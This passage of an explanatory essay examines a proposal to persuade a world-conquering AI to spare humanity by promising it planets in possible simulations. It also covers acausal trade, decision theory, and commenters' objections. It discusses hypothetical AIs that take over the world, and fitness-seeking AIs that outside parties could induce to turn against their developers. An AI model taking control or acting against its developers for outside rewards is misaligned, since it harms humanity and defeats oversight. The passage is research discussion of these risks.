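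A fanatic has good reason to delay its promise. By waiting, it forfeits an offer worth 1.2 planets, but it might discover a rival offer worth 100 million. If it already suspects that such offers exist, it will want to think about them first, even though investigating the simulation hypothesis counts as a refusal under Matolcsi's rules. The bounded AI has less reason to wait because, at a q of 20 percent, it knows in advance that no offer with a probability of 10⁻¹² can compete.

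For a fanatic, the proposal therefore seems to need an AI that is smart enough to take over the world but hasn't yet thought much about who else might be simulating it. Matolcsi suggests this could happen because human simulators may be the first and most salient hypothesis the AI considers. The AI would then make its promise to humanity before making one to anyone else. Reading his post would give an AI another reason to think of human simulators first, which is partly why he wrote it.

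Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Matolcsi posted the proposal, warned that anyone who fools a young superintelligence should expect retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he isn't trying to fool it, because the deal is good for the AI by its own standards. That is true if his offer is the only one the AI considers. A fanatical AI that later considered rival offers might judge the promise very bad or very good, depending on where it stopped considering them.

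Some AIs might not want planets. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses AIs that want reward or some similar mark of success in training. Some of them would care only about the result of a single action, so they might not care about a prize that arrived much later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) notes that many of these AIs could be satisfied with few resources and might respond to incentives from people or AIs outside the project. This would make it easier to reward them for sparing humanity, but also easier for an adversary to induce them to turn against their developers.

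### Would anyone pay?

The AI also has to trust the humans to keep the deal. Wei Dai objects that nobody today can bind the people who will control the universe after alignment succeeds. Matolcsi had said he would commit now, while he is still afraid for his friends, because a safe and wealthy future self might no longer think that one planet was worth ten. Dai compares this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore.

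Matolcsi thought that an adult might keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that rich people today can easily spare such sums because each additional dollar does less for them, while future people who valued every planet equally would feel the full loss. Another commenter, Buck Shlegeris, thought it safer to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, since acausal trade might be dangerous.

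The AI may accept the offer even if it isn't sure of being paid. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that simulators who run the test will pay, sparing the humans in the simulation is worth five planets instead of ten, and the threshold for q rises from 1/11 to 1/6. At a q of 20 percent, the linear AI would still accept, but it would refuse if the chance of payment fell below 40 percent.

Updateless decision theory might make a promise unnecessary. Under this theory, which Dai originally proposed, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which world it was in. Survivors who followed it would honor the offer because they could have been the ones who lost, and an AI that followed it would keep sparing humanity even after becoming certain it was in base reality. Dai no longer fully endorses the theory. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also took part in the discussion, cares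 only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act on behalf of worlds that turned out not to exist. An AI with his view would need to bind itself before it learned which world it was in.

### Trading small universes for large ones

The survivors don't all need to agree, because people who value planets differently can trade. Matolcsi expects a strict utilitarian to reject his scheme, since it gives up more planets than it saves. The planets will come from people who mainly want Earth's inhabitants to live and who won't much miss a few out of billions.

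Dai described a more general trade of this kind in 2014. Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They give even odds to a universe that can support 10¹²⁰ computing operations and one that can support at least 3↑↑↑3. Tom promises Eve everything he owns, a million dollars, if the universe is the small one. In return, Eve promises him $100,000 if it is the large one. Tom gladly accepts because a little influence over the large universe is worth more to him than all his influence over the small one.

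Dai then imagined the same bargain within one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The part of the person with unbounded values would give up influence in small universes in exchange for more influence in large ones. Our universe now appears to be one of the small ones. If the person should act as though the parts had made this deal, the part with unbounded values should have little influence here, and the person should worry much less about wasting the resources of distant galaxies.

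Dai wasn't convinced, because he still seemed to care about the waste, and it wasn't clear that a deal nobody had made should bind him. His later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* allows that a total utilitarian might reject the argument, and suggests looking instead for sources of value far greater than anything our universe could provide.

Such a deal could also keep a 1 percent credence in linear values from making an AI fanatical. If its bounded and linear sides bargained instead of adding up their utilities, the linear side might give up its influence over a universe with only 10²⁰ planets. The bounded side would then decide what happened to the humans, and it would lose very little by leaving them their planet.

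But the deal requires the AI to know which kind of universe it is in, which is hard to establish because a small universe might be a simulation running in a vast one. Matolcsi thinks that if we are in a simulation, most of what we can hope for may come from simulators whose universe is far bigger than ours. The linear side would therefore see the decision about the humans as a rare chance to influence a large universe, and would give up its say in almost everything else to control that decision.
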